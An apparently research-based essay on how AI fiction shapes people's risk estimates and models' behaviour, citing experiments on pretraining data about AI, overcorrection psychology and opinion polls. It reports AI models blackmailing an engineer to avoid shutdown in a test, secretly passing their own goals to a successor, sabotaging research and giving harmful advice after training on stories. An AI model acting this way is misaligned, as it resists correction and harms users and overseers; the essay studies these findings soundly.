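The argument is that a bad idea usually needs help to become famous. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about the future, 100 sound and 900 bad. Novelists can't tell which are which, so they use a tenth of each. The public hears about all the sound ideas and every idea in the novels, but only 81 of the 810 bad ideas that novelists don't use.

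People have now heard of 271 ideas. Of the 171 that no novelist used, 90 are sound, just over half. Of the 100 that novelists used, only 10 are sound. Among ideas that people have heard of, appearing in fiction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.19, which can arise even if novelists don't prefer false ideas. This is almost exactly the ratio the insurer needed to justify 2%.

This argument doesn't support the insurer, though. One in ten of the novelists' ideas is sound, the same share as among all 1,000 ideas. The argument only removes the extra credit an idea gets for being well known. Someone who believes in an AI takeover because so many people are talking about it should drop that credit when they learn that films made the idea famous. The insurer would have said 10% without the films, so she has nothing to subtract unless she had given the idea extra credit for its fame. The argument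 also matters much less for someone who has read the results of shutdown tests, because they no longer need to guess how good an idea is from how it reached them.

People who find an AI takeover ridiculous usually have other reasons too: human consumption has grown for some 12,000 years, clever theories often fail in unexpected ways, and people who warn of disaster can gain attention or donations. Each of these arguments needs its own answer. The growth trend, for instance, suggests that the future will contain many things that someone made on purpose, but not that people will benefit from them. The strength of these arguments doesn't come from films, and someone who has already counted them shouldn't lower the estimate again because a takeover also happens in *The Matrix*.

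Some people answer sceptics by listing other present-day uses of AI that, like predictive policing, appeared in fiction first. In Damon Knight's "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition and wins. In 2022, judges at the Colorado State Fair gave a blue ribbon to a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. A comic from 1953 shows robots that discriminate against one another by the colour of their casing. But a list of successes leaves out faster-than-light travel, teleportation and antigravity, so we cannot use it to estimate the likelihood ratio.

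Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture, 17 years before HAL appeared on screen, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The worry didn't come from Hollywood, but Turing's remark doesn't separate it from fiction, because he referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in the same sentence. He also gave a reason, that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and others can judge that reason without knowing whether he had read Butler.

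### When models learn from the stories

The calculations so far have assumed that a story does not affect whether its scenario happens. This is not quite true, since engineers sometimes build things they have read about, and it is even less true of language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, including novels. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

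A model first learns to predict how a text continues (*pretraining*), then to be a helpful assistant and solve problems (*post-training*). The worry is that a model playing an AI under threat will continue the scene as a science fiction writer would. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means acting against what developers or users intend. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes the idea of being an AI as carrying "concerning baggage" from characters such as HAL and the Terminator, and calls for better role models in training data. According to the summary of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. That distinction is harder to draw if models learn from those tales.

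The effect would push the likelihood ratio for this behaviour above 1. Many stories about machines resisting shutdown would then be a reason to expect slightly more resistance rather than to discount the possibility.

A resemblance between films and real misbehaviour is not enough to show that fiction caused it. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher interviewed for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, notes that many observed failures closely match earlier online predictions. Models might have learned to misbehave from those predictions, the predictions might have been right, or researchers might be finding only what they look for. Turner thinks the learning mechanism is probably real but calls the problem "pretty hypothetical". A science fiction writer who commented on the article thinks that fictional and real machines both resist shutdown because staying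 on helps them reach their goals.

Experiments can separate these explanations by changing what a model learns from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained a set of small models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI, including text about characters like HAL, lowered this to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it from 45% to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

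The harmful effect held up much less well than the helpful one. Tice and colleagues tested the models on textbook questions for which they had written no matching documents. On these, the extra examples of bad behaviour made no difference, while the good examples cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. After post-training, the model given extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, though some variants given the bad examples late in training stayed worse. The researchers suggest that learning a clear representation of bad behaviour may make a model easier to train out of it. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and technical writing about AI along with the stories, and the added documents included research papers as well as film plots.

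Anthropic has connected the effect to a failure in its own models. In a fictional test scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and had not covered a model acting by itself with tools. They think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

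The researchers then trained models on new stories about AI behaving well, none specifically about blackmail. Together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, such stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that older stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Anthropic's public statement was firmer than the technical work. According to the news article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, the company attributed the behaviour primarily to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself.

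Even stories with no AI in them can change how a model behaves. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character responded to an insult by slipping harmful advice into a reply. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone. It never did so when the user stayed polite. Models also picked up more from characters who resembled them, so a helpful assistant learned more from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. If the same holds for fictional machines, a model may pick up more bad behavior from HAL, who is courteous and competent for much of the film, than from the Terminator.

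These stories came at the end of training, where a small amount of text can have a large effect. A novel in the pretraining data influences the final model only if its effect lasts through all the later training. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that such effects mostly don't last, pointing out that Claude behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be and very little like a film robot. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made it more likely to cheat on tasks. Post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

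OpenAI's results also support this. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained versions of a larger model, similar to o4-mini, on the documents that Tice and colleagues had written, then trained them to reason. The documents still had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, but it was smaller. In realistic conversations, models trained on good examples and models trained on bad ones behaved similarly overall, and both behaved at least as well as models given no examples. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers had left out safety training, so it can't explain why the effect faded.

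An experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile these findings. The researchers trained a model on many documents about dispatchers who choose merchant ships according to a charter of rules. They then trained it on practice examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers changed just 2% of the practice examples to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The background documents had a strong influence when later training didn't favour either the charter or profit, but lost most of it once a few examples favoured profit.

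If AI fiction works like this, it will affect models mainly in situations that developers overlooked in training. That fits Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail, but none of these experiments removed only fiction. *Are Misaligned LLMs Acting Out Sci-Fi Stories?* proposes an easier test, which would present scenarios in a dramatic or a realistic style and ask the model either to write a story or to predict what would really happen. If the dramatic style led to more misbehaviour even when the model was asked for a prediction, that would suggest that the rogue-AI plot affects models outside fiction.

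Whether the insurer should change her 10% estimate depends on how she reached it. If she used tests of current models, the results already include whatever those models learned from films, so she should not add anything for it. If she reasoned that software has no survival instinct and so no reason to resist shutdown, she overlooked that it might learn from films to act as if it had one, and her estimate may be a little low.

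## Why corrections for a suspected bias can overshoot

Because the example included the figure the insurer would have given without films, she could correct her estimate exactly. Real people have to guess that figure. If they overestimate how far films have moved them, their corrected estimates will be too low, even when they are trying to be fair. Psychologists have tested this idea on people judging speakers, politicians, defendants and surnames. None of their experiments concerns AI, so applying the results to AI fiction is an extrapolation.

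### The flexible correction model

In the 1990s the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed the *flexible correction model*, which explains how people try to remove an unwanted influence from a judgment. Petty and colleagues divide the process into four steps. First, the hospital manager must be willing and able to look for biases in her thinking. Second, she must find a possible bias, such as the influence of HAL. Third, she needs a naive theory of how HAL affected her estimate. Fourth, she must be willing and able to change her estimate to match that theory.

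The manager may want to be accurate and still not start correcting for a bias. She could spend a week reading about hospital agents without asking whether her initial estimate came from a film. Petty and colleagues treat thinking hard about the evidence and correcting for a bias as separate kinds of effort, and people can do either without the other.

Which way she corrects also depends on her theory. She will lower her estimate if she believes HAL made real systems seem more dangerous, and raise it if she believes they seem tame next to HAL.

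Suppose she removes exactly as much as she thinks HAL added. In percentage points, which are cruder than odds but easier to follow, her answer is then:

corrected estimate = estimate without the fiction + actual influence − believed influence

For the manager, that is 20 + 10 − 25 = 5. She overcorrects whenever she overestimates the influence. For the viewer who grew up with WALL-E, the actual influence is negative, so any subtraction makes the bias worse.

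An exaggerated theory doesn't always produce an overshoot, because people may correct for only part of the bias they suspect. If the manager thinks HAL added 25 points but feels unsure and subtracts only 10, she arrives at 20% by luck.

Experience can mislead people about how large their biases are when their own choices affect which cases they learn from. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) models a decision-maker in this position. Suppose a hospital considers six AI products, each of which would save £50,000 a year. Staff predict £60,000 for three of them and £40,000 for the others, so their predictions are right on average. The manager buys the three with the high predictions and finds that each saves £10,000 less than predicted. She concludes that staff exaggerate and subtracts £10,000 from every later prediction, including those that are already too low.

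Someone who follows up only the most frightening predictions about AI could learn to discount such predictions too much in the same way, because they would remember the warnings that proved exaggerated without having checked the forecasts that proved too mild.

### Correcting for a bias that isn't there

Petty and colleagues tested the model on students at Ohio State University. In their first experiment, 120 students read an interview with a college official who had worked at the rival University of Michigan. The official either praised Ohio State's students or called them less mature than Michigan's. Everyone then read the official's speech in favour of requiring students to pass a set of exams to graduate. Just before the students gave their opinions of the exams, the researchers asked half of them not to let their feelings about the speaker influence their ratings.

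Without this request, students liked the proposal more when it came from the likable official. The average scores were 0.18 for the likable official and −0.35 for the dislikable one, on a scale where zero is the overall average. With the request, they were −0.07 and 0.23. Petty and colleagues conclude that the effect of likability disappeared, which suggests that people can correct by about the right amount. But the dislikable official scored slightly higher, and with about 30 students per average, the experiment was too small to distinguish an accurate correction from a modest overcorrection.

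The speech contained either strong arguments, such as higher starting salaries for graduates who had taken the exams, or weak ones, such as the claim that anxiety would motivate students. Strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones did, but the difference was no larger among students who had corrected for the speaker than among those who had not. The students who had corrected adjusted their opinions without paying more attention to the arguments. If the same holds for AI, someone can correct an estimate for the influence of HAL without becoming any more likely to look at the shutdown tests.

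In the second experiment, the dislikable official became more persuasive than the likable one, the reversal mentioned earlier. This time all 56 students read the strong arguments. Half had good reason to read carefully, because the exams might start the following year. The others learned that the exams were ten years away and had to keep a seven-digit number in mind as they read.

Without a request to ignore the speaker, distracted readers gave the likable official's proposal 12.1 on a scale from −16 to 16, and gave 6.0 to the proposal from the dislikable official, who had insulted them. Careful readers gave 9.0 and 8.4, so likability had hardly affected them. The request produced a similar correction in both groups. Averaged across the groups, support for the dislikable official's proposal was 11.6 with the request and 7.2 without it, while support for the likable official's was slightly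 lower with the request. This roughly cancelled the bias among distracted readers, but careful readers had almost no bias to cancel, so they ended up favouring the dislikable official's proposal.

We should expect this if people correct for the influence they believe in and can't detect the real one. The experiment had only about seven students in each of its eight groups, though, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

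Midway through the study, Ohio State's unbeaten football team lost to Michigan, and the researchers analysed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions did not correct at all when asked to set aside their feelings about the former Michigan official. Petty and colleagues suspect that people may not correct for strong feelings that seem justified. Someone who thinks *The Terminator* is a fair warning has no reason to discount it, and the model doesn't predict that they will.

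### Explaining why something comes to mind

HAL might come to the manager's mind because machines often resist shutdown, or because *2001* is a famous film. The more confident she is of the second explanation, the less she can infer about real machines from recalling HAL. Oppenheimer (2004), in *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks*, found that people reason this way about their own memories without being told to. When they estimated how common surnames were, they gave less weight to how easily a name came to mind if it was famous. They did the same with their own surnames, and with their own initials when they estimated how common letters were.

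These experiments are close to the case of AI fiction, since fame also explains why people remember HAL. They show that people stop relying on ease of recall when they have another explanation for it. To establish overcorrection, they would also have to show that people give lower estimates for famous surnames than for equally common surnames without famous bearers.

UBC Sauder's *The Simple Life* describes earlier experiments by Oppenheimer in which people did rank familiar things below unfamiliar ones. Most people who had to choose between a small local city and one Oppenheimer had invented said the invented city had more inhabitants. The result was similar for cities famous for something other than their size. But people may have known that the familiar city was small, and it is sensible to guess that an unknown city is bigger than one you know to be small.

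A better test would change only how people explain what they remember. In *The availability heuristic revisited*, researchers led some of 28 undergraduates to believe that an irrelevant feature of the setting was helping them recall examples, and others to believe that it was hindering them. Those who thought it helped gave the lowest estimates of how common such examples were, and those who thought it hindered them gave the highest. Because the feature was irrelevant, any allowance for its supposed help was too large. But the sample was very small, and films, unlike the irrelevant feature, really do make HAL easier to remember.

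An AI system that slowly corrupts patient records would make a poor film, so few people can recall an example. Someone who applied the students' reasoning consistently would lower their estimate for HAL and raise their estimate for the corrupted records. If they only lower the first, they haven't corrected for how hard undramatic failures are to recall.

People who stop trusting the ease of recall still have to base their answer on something. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe an experiment in which people recalled either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. Finding twelve is hard, and people normally take that as a sign that they aren't very assertive. When participants could blame distracting music for the difficulty, they went by the number of examples instead, and those who had recalled twelve rated themselves as more assertive than those who had recalled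 six. By analogy, a manager who stops trusting how easily HAL comes to mind may judge by what she can remember. If the only AI failures she can remember are from films, and she has just ruled those out, she is left with only the products she uses every day.

### After a retraction

A film's influence can build up over decades, which makes it hard to measure. Experiments with retracted information avoid this problem. Researchers give people a piece of information, take it back, and compare their judgments with those of people who never received it.

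One experiment described in the law journal article *Overcorrection* compared two job candidates. One had two positive letters of recommendation. The other had two positive letters and a negative one, which later turned out to be irrelevant. The remaining evidence was the same for both, but people thought the second candidate was better.

Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler, in *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere*, found the same kind of overshoot in the opposite direction. They invented a state senator, Michael Davis, and a newspaper story that credited him with a law giving some students free tuition. A second story retracted the claim because the newspaper had confused him with another senator, Harold Davis. In the first experiment, with 253 students, those who saw only a biography rated their feelings towards Michael at 6.6 out of 10. Those who also read the false story gave him 7.1, and those who read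 the story and the retraction gave him 5.8. The retraction therefore lowered his rating by 1.3 points after the false story had raised it by 0.5, roughly the same proportion as the manager's 25-point correction for a 10-point influence.

Students might have marked Michael down because Harold, who had really sponsored the law, looked better by comparison. A second experiment, with 323 students, tested this by asking some of them about Michael alone. It also included a version in which the false story blamed Michael for stopping the law. The students rated him three times:

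| False story and question | After the biography | After the false story | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, Michael rated alone | 6.6 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Praise, both senators rated | 6.8 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Blame, Michael rated alone | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Blame, both senators rated | 6.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Students overcorrected for the praise in both versions, and they overcorrected more when they rated Michael alone, so the comparison with Harold can't explain the overcorrection. After the false blame, they corrected too little. When they rated Michael alone, he recovered only 1.5 of the 2 points he had lost. The small shortfall in the last row was not statistically significant. A third experiment, with 997 students, tested whether students marked Michael down because he could have sponsored the law but hadn't. Some learned that he had not yet joined the legislature at the time,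 and they marked him down about as much as the others did.

This is the most thorough evidence of overcorrection here, since the effect appeared in three experiments at two universities. But films about dangerous AI are more like the false blame than the false praise, and the students undercorrected for blame. By that comparison, the experiments suggest that people will keep some fear of AI even after they reject the films.

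Cobb and colleagues argue that praise for a politician has less effect than people assume, partly because it clashes with the low opinion most people have of politicians. Readers who correct for the praise therefore remove more than it added. Blame fits that low opinion and has more effect than people realize, so some of its effect remains after they correct for it. The same explanation would fit the job candidate, whose negative letter clashed with two good ones. It would also mean that the effect of AI fiction depends on what the viewer already thinks. A manager who thinks of AI as helpful software might overcorrect for HAL, while one who already distrusts AI might undercorrect. This is a guess, but it could be tested. Cobb and colleagues did not ask students how much they thought the story had influenced them, so even in the original experiments, the idea that students overestimated its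 influence is an inference from the overshoot.

Jurors offer a closer parallel to people estimating how AI could fail, because they also judge how likely it is that something is true. In *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, Sommers and Kassin (2001) gave mock jurors a trial summary that included an incriminating wiretap. Some were told to disregard it because it was unreliable, others because the police had violated the defendant's rights. Jurors who enjoy thinking hard about problems disregarded the wiretap when told it was unreliable, but not when told the police had violated the defendant's rights. Those told it was unreliable also showed signs of overcorrecting, because they gave a lower probability of guilt than similar jurors who had never heard of a wiretap.

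The result suggests that reflective people aren't protected from overcorrecting, and may even be more prone to it, because they are the ones who bother to correct. On a more charitable reading, though, a juror might reason that a prosecutor who relies on a bad recording probably has a weak case. That would be a new inference from the wiretap, and it could be sound.

Stronger evidence may also lead to larger corrections. *When strong evidence has less impact than weak evidence* (Schul and Goren, 1997) reports three experiments in which participants read several testimonies, one of which was either strong or weak evidence of guilt. The strong version led to higher judgments of guilt than the weak one when participants could use it, but to lower judgments when they were told to ignore it. This held whether the difference in strength came from the witness's confidence, signs of the witness's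 age, or how abnormal the defendant's actions were. Participants may have overcorrected for strong testimony, undercorrected for weak testimony, or done both. Either way, the results suggest that people might discount a gripping film more than a forgettable one.

### Reminders and untrustworthy sources

Viewers know from the start that a film is fiction, and nobody retracts it later. A sceptic who says "that's just *Terminator*" reminds the listener where an idea may have come from and implies that the source is unreliable. In laboratory experiments, both kinds of remark have reversed the direction of a bias.

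People usually judge something more favourably when they hear that it is 99% pure than when they hear that it is 1% impure. Seta, Seta and McCormick (2020), in *An overcorrection framing effect*, found this effect without any prompting. When they prompted people to consider the complementary figure, the negative description produced the more favourable judgment. In a third experiment, describing the source of the information as untrustworthy produced the same reversal. This result is relevant to AI fiction because Hollywood is an untrustworthy source on computer security. But Seta and colleagues attribute the reversal to the ideas that the prompts bring to mind, so it doesn't directly support the flexible correction model.

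*Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* describes an experiment in which 83 students saw words related to a character trait, in what seemed to be a separate task, and then judged a person whose behaviour could be seen as good or bad. Their judgments normally moved towards the trait, but moved away from it when the researchers reminded them of the earlier task. Attempts to replicate other experiments with this kind of priming have often failed, so the result needs support from more than these 83 students.

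### When people correct too little, or not at all

Research on television tests this more directly, since it concerns stories and what viewers believe about the world. Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998) found that heavy viewers' beliefs about society were closer to what television shows than light viewers' beliefs were, and attributed this to viewers' failure to discount examples that came from television. Pasteur (2008), whose master's thesis extends their work, reports that heavy viewers' beliefs were no closer to television than light viewers' when a task beforehand had made people aware of television as a possible source of their beliefs.

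This is probably the best evidence against a general tendency to overcorrect for fiction. If the reminder had made heavy viewers overcorrect, their beliefs should have become less like television than light viewers' beliefs, but that was not the reported result. The comparison is imperfect because light viewers have also seen plenty of television, and a reminder could push both groups too far.

Pasteur's own study tested whether heavy viewers see older people as television portrays them, and it did not reproduce the earlier pattern. When people estimated how many older people there are, they discounted television with or without a reminder of it. When they judged what older people are like, they still relied on television even after a reminder. For instance, heavy viewers were more likely to see people over 65 as sexless and unintentionally funny. The study was a small step and not a fully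 randomized experiment, but the contrast is worth testing with AI. People may readily discount films when they estimate *how often* AI will fail, but still rely on films to picture *what* a failing AI is like.

People can also absorb claims from a story without noticing them. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, gave students stories that contained errors about the real world and later tested their general knowledge. Students did not rely on the stories less when they were warned about the errors, or when they were given easier stories, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes. They did rely on the stories less when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, but Dreyer (2013) reports that students repeated about 5% of the errors they had spotted.

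In terms of the flexible correction model, these students mostly failed at the second step. They knew something in the story was wrong but did not find it. The error may be even harder to find years later. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, point out that people can recognise fiction from cues such as a book's cover or the inside of a theatre, but these cues are usually missing when they remember something from it. The researchers think people still mostly keep fact and fiction apart, but sometimes come to believe things from fiction that are false. In one study, people who knew they were reading a story later came to believe that the Atlantic was the largest ocean.

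The same step matters in *The smell of bias*, which reports three studies with 333 undergraduates. Researchers told some students that the context was biasing their judgment and that they should correct for it, and these students corrected in every condition. They told others only to correct if they felt there might be a bias, and these students did so when its source was obvious but not when it was subtle. That would fit the other results, but one of the paper's authors, Diederik Stapel, admitted in 2011 to inventing data for many of his studies. The finding deserves little weight until someone else confirms it.

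### When AI fiction is likely to cause an overshoot

The experiments suggest that people are most likely to overshoot when they notice an obvious influence, consider it illegitimate and overestimate its strength. AI fiction often seems to meet the first condition. Almost everyone notices that a rogue computer resembles HAL, and someone else will probably point it out to those who don't.

People also tend to want to correct for science fiction's influence. *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) describes corrections as attempts to remove influences that people see as "illegitimate or unwanted", and few people want a film to determine their estimate of a real danger. The paper reports that mock jurors were more willing to ignore unreliable evidence than evidence the police had obtained improperly, and a film plot is unreliable evidence about real machines.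 Specialists who don't want to sound like film fans have another reason to discount it.

It is less certain that people overestimate how much films influence their own estimates, although this condition matters most. Many people say that films have shaped their view of AI, while the average effect of watching science fiction on attitudes seems to be small, which suggests that people exaggerate this influence. But nobody seems to have asked people how many points a film added to their estimate and compared the answers with the real effect. The surveys could also have missed an influence that nearly everyone shares.

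In the laboratory, the students corrected for one story, speaker or witness they had met minutes earlier, often because a researcher had asked them to. A viewer may have seen dozens of fictional machines over 40 years. We don't know whether this long exposure leads people to overestimate the influence, or makes it so familiar that they forget to correct for it. Petty and colleagues suggest that corrections can become automatic with practice. If so, someone who has dismissed many AI scenarios as science fiction may keep doing it without deciding to.

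A mention of *The Terminator* could lower someone's estimate even if they aren't correcting for the film's influence. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post, describes experiments in which people who heard a weak reason to expect something became less confident that it would happen. In one, weak evidence in favour of an outcome of the 2010 US midterm elections made people less willing to bet on it. The researchers think people concentrated on the weak reason and forgot to consider others. A manager who hears "AI might refuse to shut down, like HAL" could lower her estimate in the same way, without trying to correct for the film and even if she had never been afraid of HAL.

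Finally, one person can overcorrect and undercorrect for the same film. The manager can easily notice the resemblance to HAL, so she may take 25 points off her estimate of the chance that an agent will resist shutdown. She is less likely to notice that she still imagines the failure as a single machine with a calm voice and a plan of its own. If an agent keeps running because a script restarts it whenever it stops, she may not recognize that as the failure she was asked about.

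## What people expect of AI once they set the films aside

After the hospital manager decides that a real agent won't behave like HAL, she still needs some expectation of how it will behave. If the second part of the hypothesis is right, she will settle on the benign default. Vicsek and Pinter came closest to testing this when they asked people what they could imagine AI doing and, separately, what they thought it would do.

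### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They held half of the interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students were taking science or engineering degrees or working in IT. Each student described a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and in another part of the interview explained what they expected to happen. Separating these questions was sensible because someone who talks vividly about a robot uprising may not believe in one.

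Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand, and one described her bad future with just "Like the Matrix!" Students found good futures harder to describe and tended to offer something brief, such as better healthcare, or something close to what people already have at home, such as robot vacuum cleaners and voice-controlled lights.

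The students expected much milder futures than the bad ones they had described. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most thought that films contain a kernel of truth but exaggerate it enormously. They considered the disasters unlikely to happen as shown and typically placed them 100 to 200 years away. They found mildly positive futures, in which machines take over the chores, more achievable. The student who had answered "Like the Matrix!" said the film was the first thing she thought of, but on reflection she didn't think it would happen like that.

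A few students said they found the films' portrayal of AI so negative that they became more favourable to it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. This is probably the nearest thing to direct evidence of overcorrection for AI fiction, but it depends on the students being right about how the films affected them. They could also have come to view AI more favourably without thinking any particular failure less likely.

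The interviews are good evidence that some people discount films without being told to, and that most of these students still kept part of the story. They can't show whether the students discounted the films too much, because nobody gave a probability and there was no comparison group of students who didn't know the films. Vicsek and Pinter warn against generalizing from a small group of students in one city. The interviews may also have produced some of the pattern, since almost any expectation looks mild next to an apocalypse the student has just described, and few people want to seem gullible in front of a researcher.

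Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. This is close to the overcorrection hypothesis, but they inferred it from the interviews. To test it, they would have needed to show students one documented failure that resembles a film and one that doesn't, and compare the reactions.

### Postponing the danger

People can also discount a danger by moving it into the distant future, which may leave its total probability unchanged. Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance of a machine uprising in the next 200 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of an uprising in the next 20 years is about 1%. If the student is sure that one can't happen for a century, that chance is zero. In both cases the student will answer "10%" when someone asks how likely an uprising is to ever happen.

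Someone who reasons like this can sound open-minded about AI risk and still see no need to do anything about it. Vicsek and Pinter cite research suggesting that people feel less motivated to act on threats that seem far away. They think that putting the danger off into the future lets students accept part of the story without finding it urgent. The interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, so a student who answered "100 to 200" was placing the danger just beyond that period.

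Several students doubted the films because a film needs conflict to hold an audience. That is a reason to expect something milder than the films show, but it doesn't imply a later date, though students may have had other good reasons to expect slow progress. They also misjudged how soon AI would do creative work. In the first wave, students often assumed that AI would not be truly creative in the foreseeable future, if ever. A few months after those interviews ended, the Midjourney picture won its ribbon at the Colorado State Fair. By the second wave, the assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over artistic work. This doesn't show that an uprising is near, but it is a reason to distrust estimates that put one a century away only because the idea feels far-fetched.

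### How the benign default could fill the gap

When people set a film aside, the easiest thing to picture instead is a slightly improved present. A student who owns a robot vacuum cleaner can imagine one that also washes the dishes. Most of the good futures in the interviews were of this kind, and "ease" was by far their most common theme. The bad futures changed everything at once, with conscious machines, uprisings and the collapse of civilization. A student who rejects these as exaggerated is left with the improved vacuum cleaner, even though nobody has argued for that future. Most of the ways a hospital agent could fail lie somewhere between these two kinds of future.

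People who set the films aside could draw on real AI failures instead, if they could think of any. In the first wave, several students had used nothing more advanced than an assistant like Siri, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. By the second wave, many had used ChatGPT or Midjourney and relied less on films. These students talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by algorithms, so relying less on films did not lead them to assume that AI was benign.

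That counts against the hypothesis, at least for harms students encounter in daily life or hear about from friends. It is less relevant to the manager's question, because someone can use a chatbot every day for years and never see an agent ignore an order to stop. Experience with AI could therefore make people more realistic about misinformation while leaving HAL as their only picture of a shutdown failure.

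A third way to reach the benign default is never to consider the risk. When researchers in Cambridge announced a project on threats to human survival, newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robot heads, and one headline referred to a "Terminator centre". A post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics discusses this coverage and describes a *silliness heuristic*, the habit of dismissing a message without further thought because it seems silly on the surface.

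A claim can seem silly because it sounds absurd or wildly improbable, because it would make no practical difference to the listener, because taking it seriously would make them look foolish, or because their community finds the idea unacceptable. Only the first reason concerns whether the claim is true, so the heuristic is broader than the absurdity bias that Yudkowsky describes. A claim can also seem silly by association. The Cambridge researchers could explain that they were worried about something quite different from the Terminator, but the picture above the article still made their work look silly. Journalists then took their idea of the subject from one another's pictures and reused them.

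In the corrections that psychologists have studied in the laboratory, people usually had a judgement and adjusted it. Someone who finds a claim about AI silly doesn't form an estimate to adjust. They keep assuming whatever they assumed before, which for many users of AI products is that the products are fine. The result looks like overcorrection because they might have listened if the claim hadn't reminded them of a film, but they haven't lowered an estimate, and telling them that their discount is too large would make no sense to them.

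The post offers examples rather than measurements, so we don't know how common this is. According to the post, people still have to ignore some claims. Hardly anyone would pay for research into the dangers of summoning demons, but most people would want astronomers to investigate an asteroid if experts disagreed about whether it would hit the Earth. The post proposes that the effort spent checking a claim should be proportional to how likely it seems, how much it would matter if true, and how much later effort the check could save. If one claim is 100 times less likely than another but 1,000 times as serious, it deserves ten times as much checking, other things being equal. Under this rule, a claim's resemblance to a film matters only if it changes how likely the claim is.

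### Other reasons for optimism

Students who are optimistic about AI may not have corrected for science fiction at all. One found the good future easier to imagine partly because he wanted it to happen. Such wishful thinking would make people expect harmless AI even without films. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that young and well-educated people may be less afraid of AI than others to begin with.

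Some reasons for optimism are good. A few students in the second wave thought that using AI had shown them how much films exaggerate, and they had learned something real, though more about chatbots than about agents that act on their own. Household machines have mostly made housework easier, so it is reasonable to expect the next ones to do the same. People can also expect both convenience and danger. An agent could save the hospital's nurses an hour a day and still keep working after someone orders it to stop.

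To find the benign default, an interviewer would have to ask people for their reasons. Suppose two people both give the manager's agent a 5% chance of ignoring a shutdown order. One explains that software does only what its owners tell it, and raises the estimate after reading about the shutdown tests. The other can't give a reason and doesn't change the estimate, whatever the tests found. Only the second seems to hold the benign default, but a survey that asks for a single figure would record the same answer for both.

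### What the polls can test

Americans are more worried about AI than we would expect if discounting films usually led people to the benign default. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. The gap was widest in a survey where 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

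People's worries about AI include outcomes they know from films. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 73% were concerned (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"), 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

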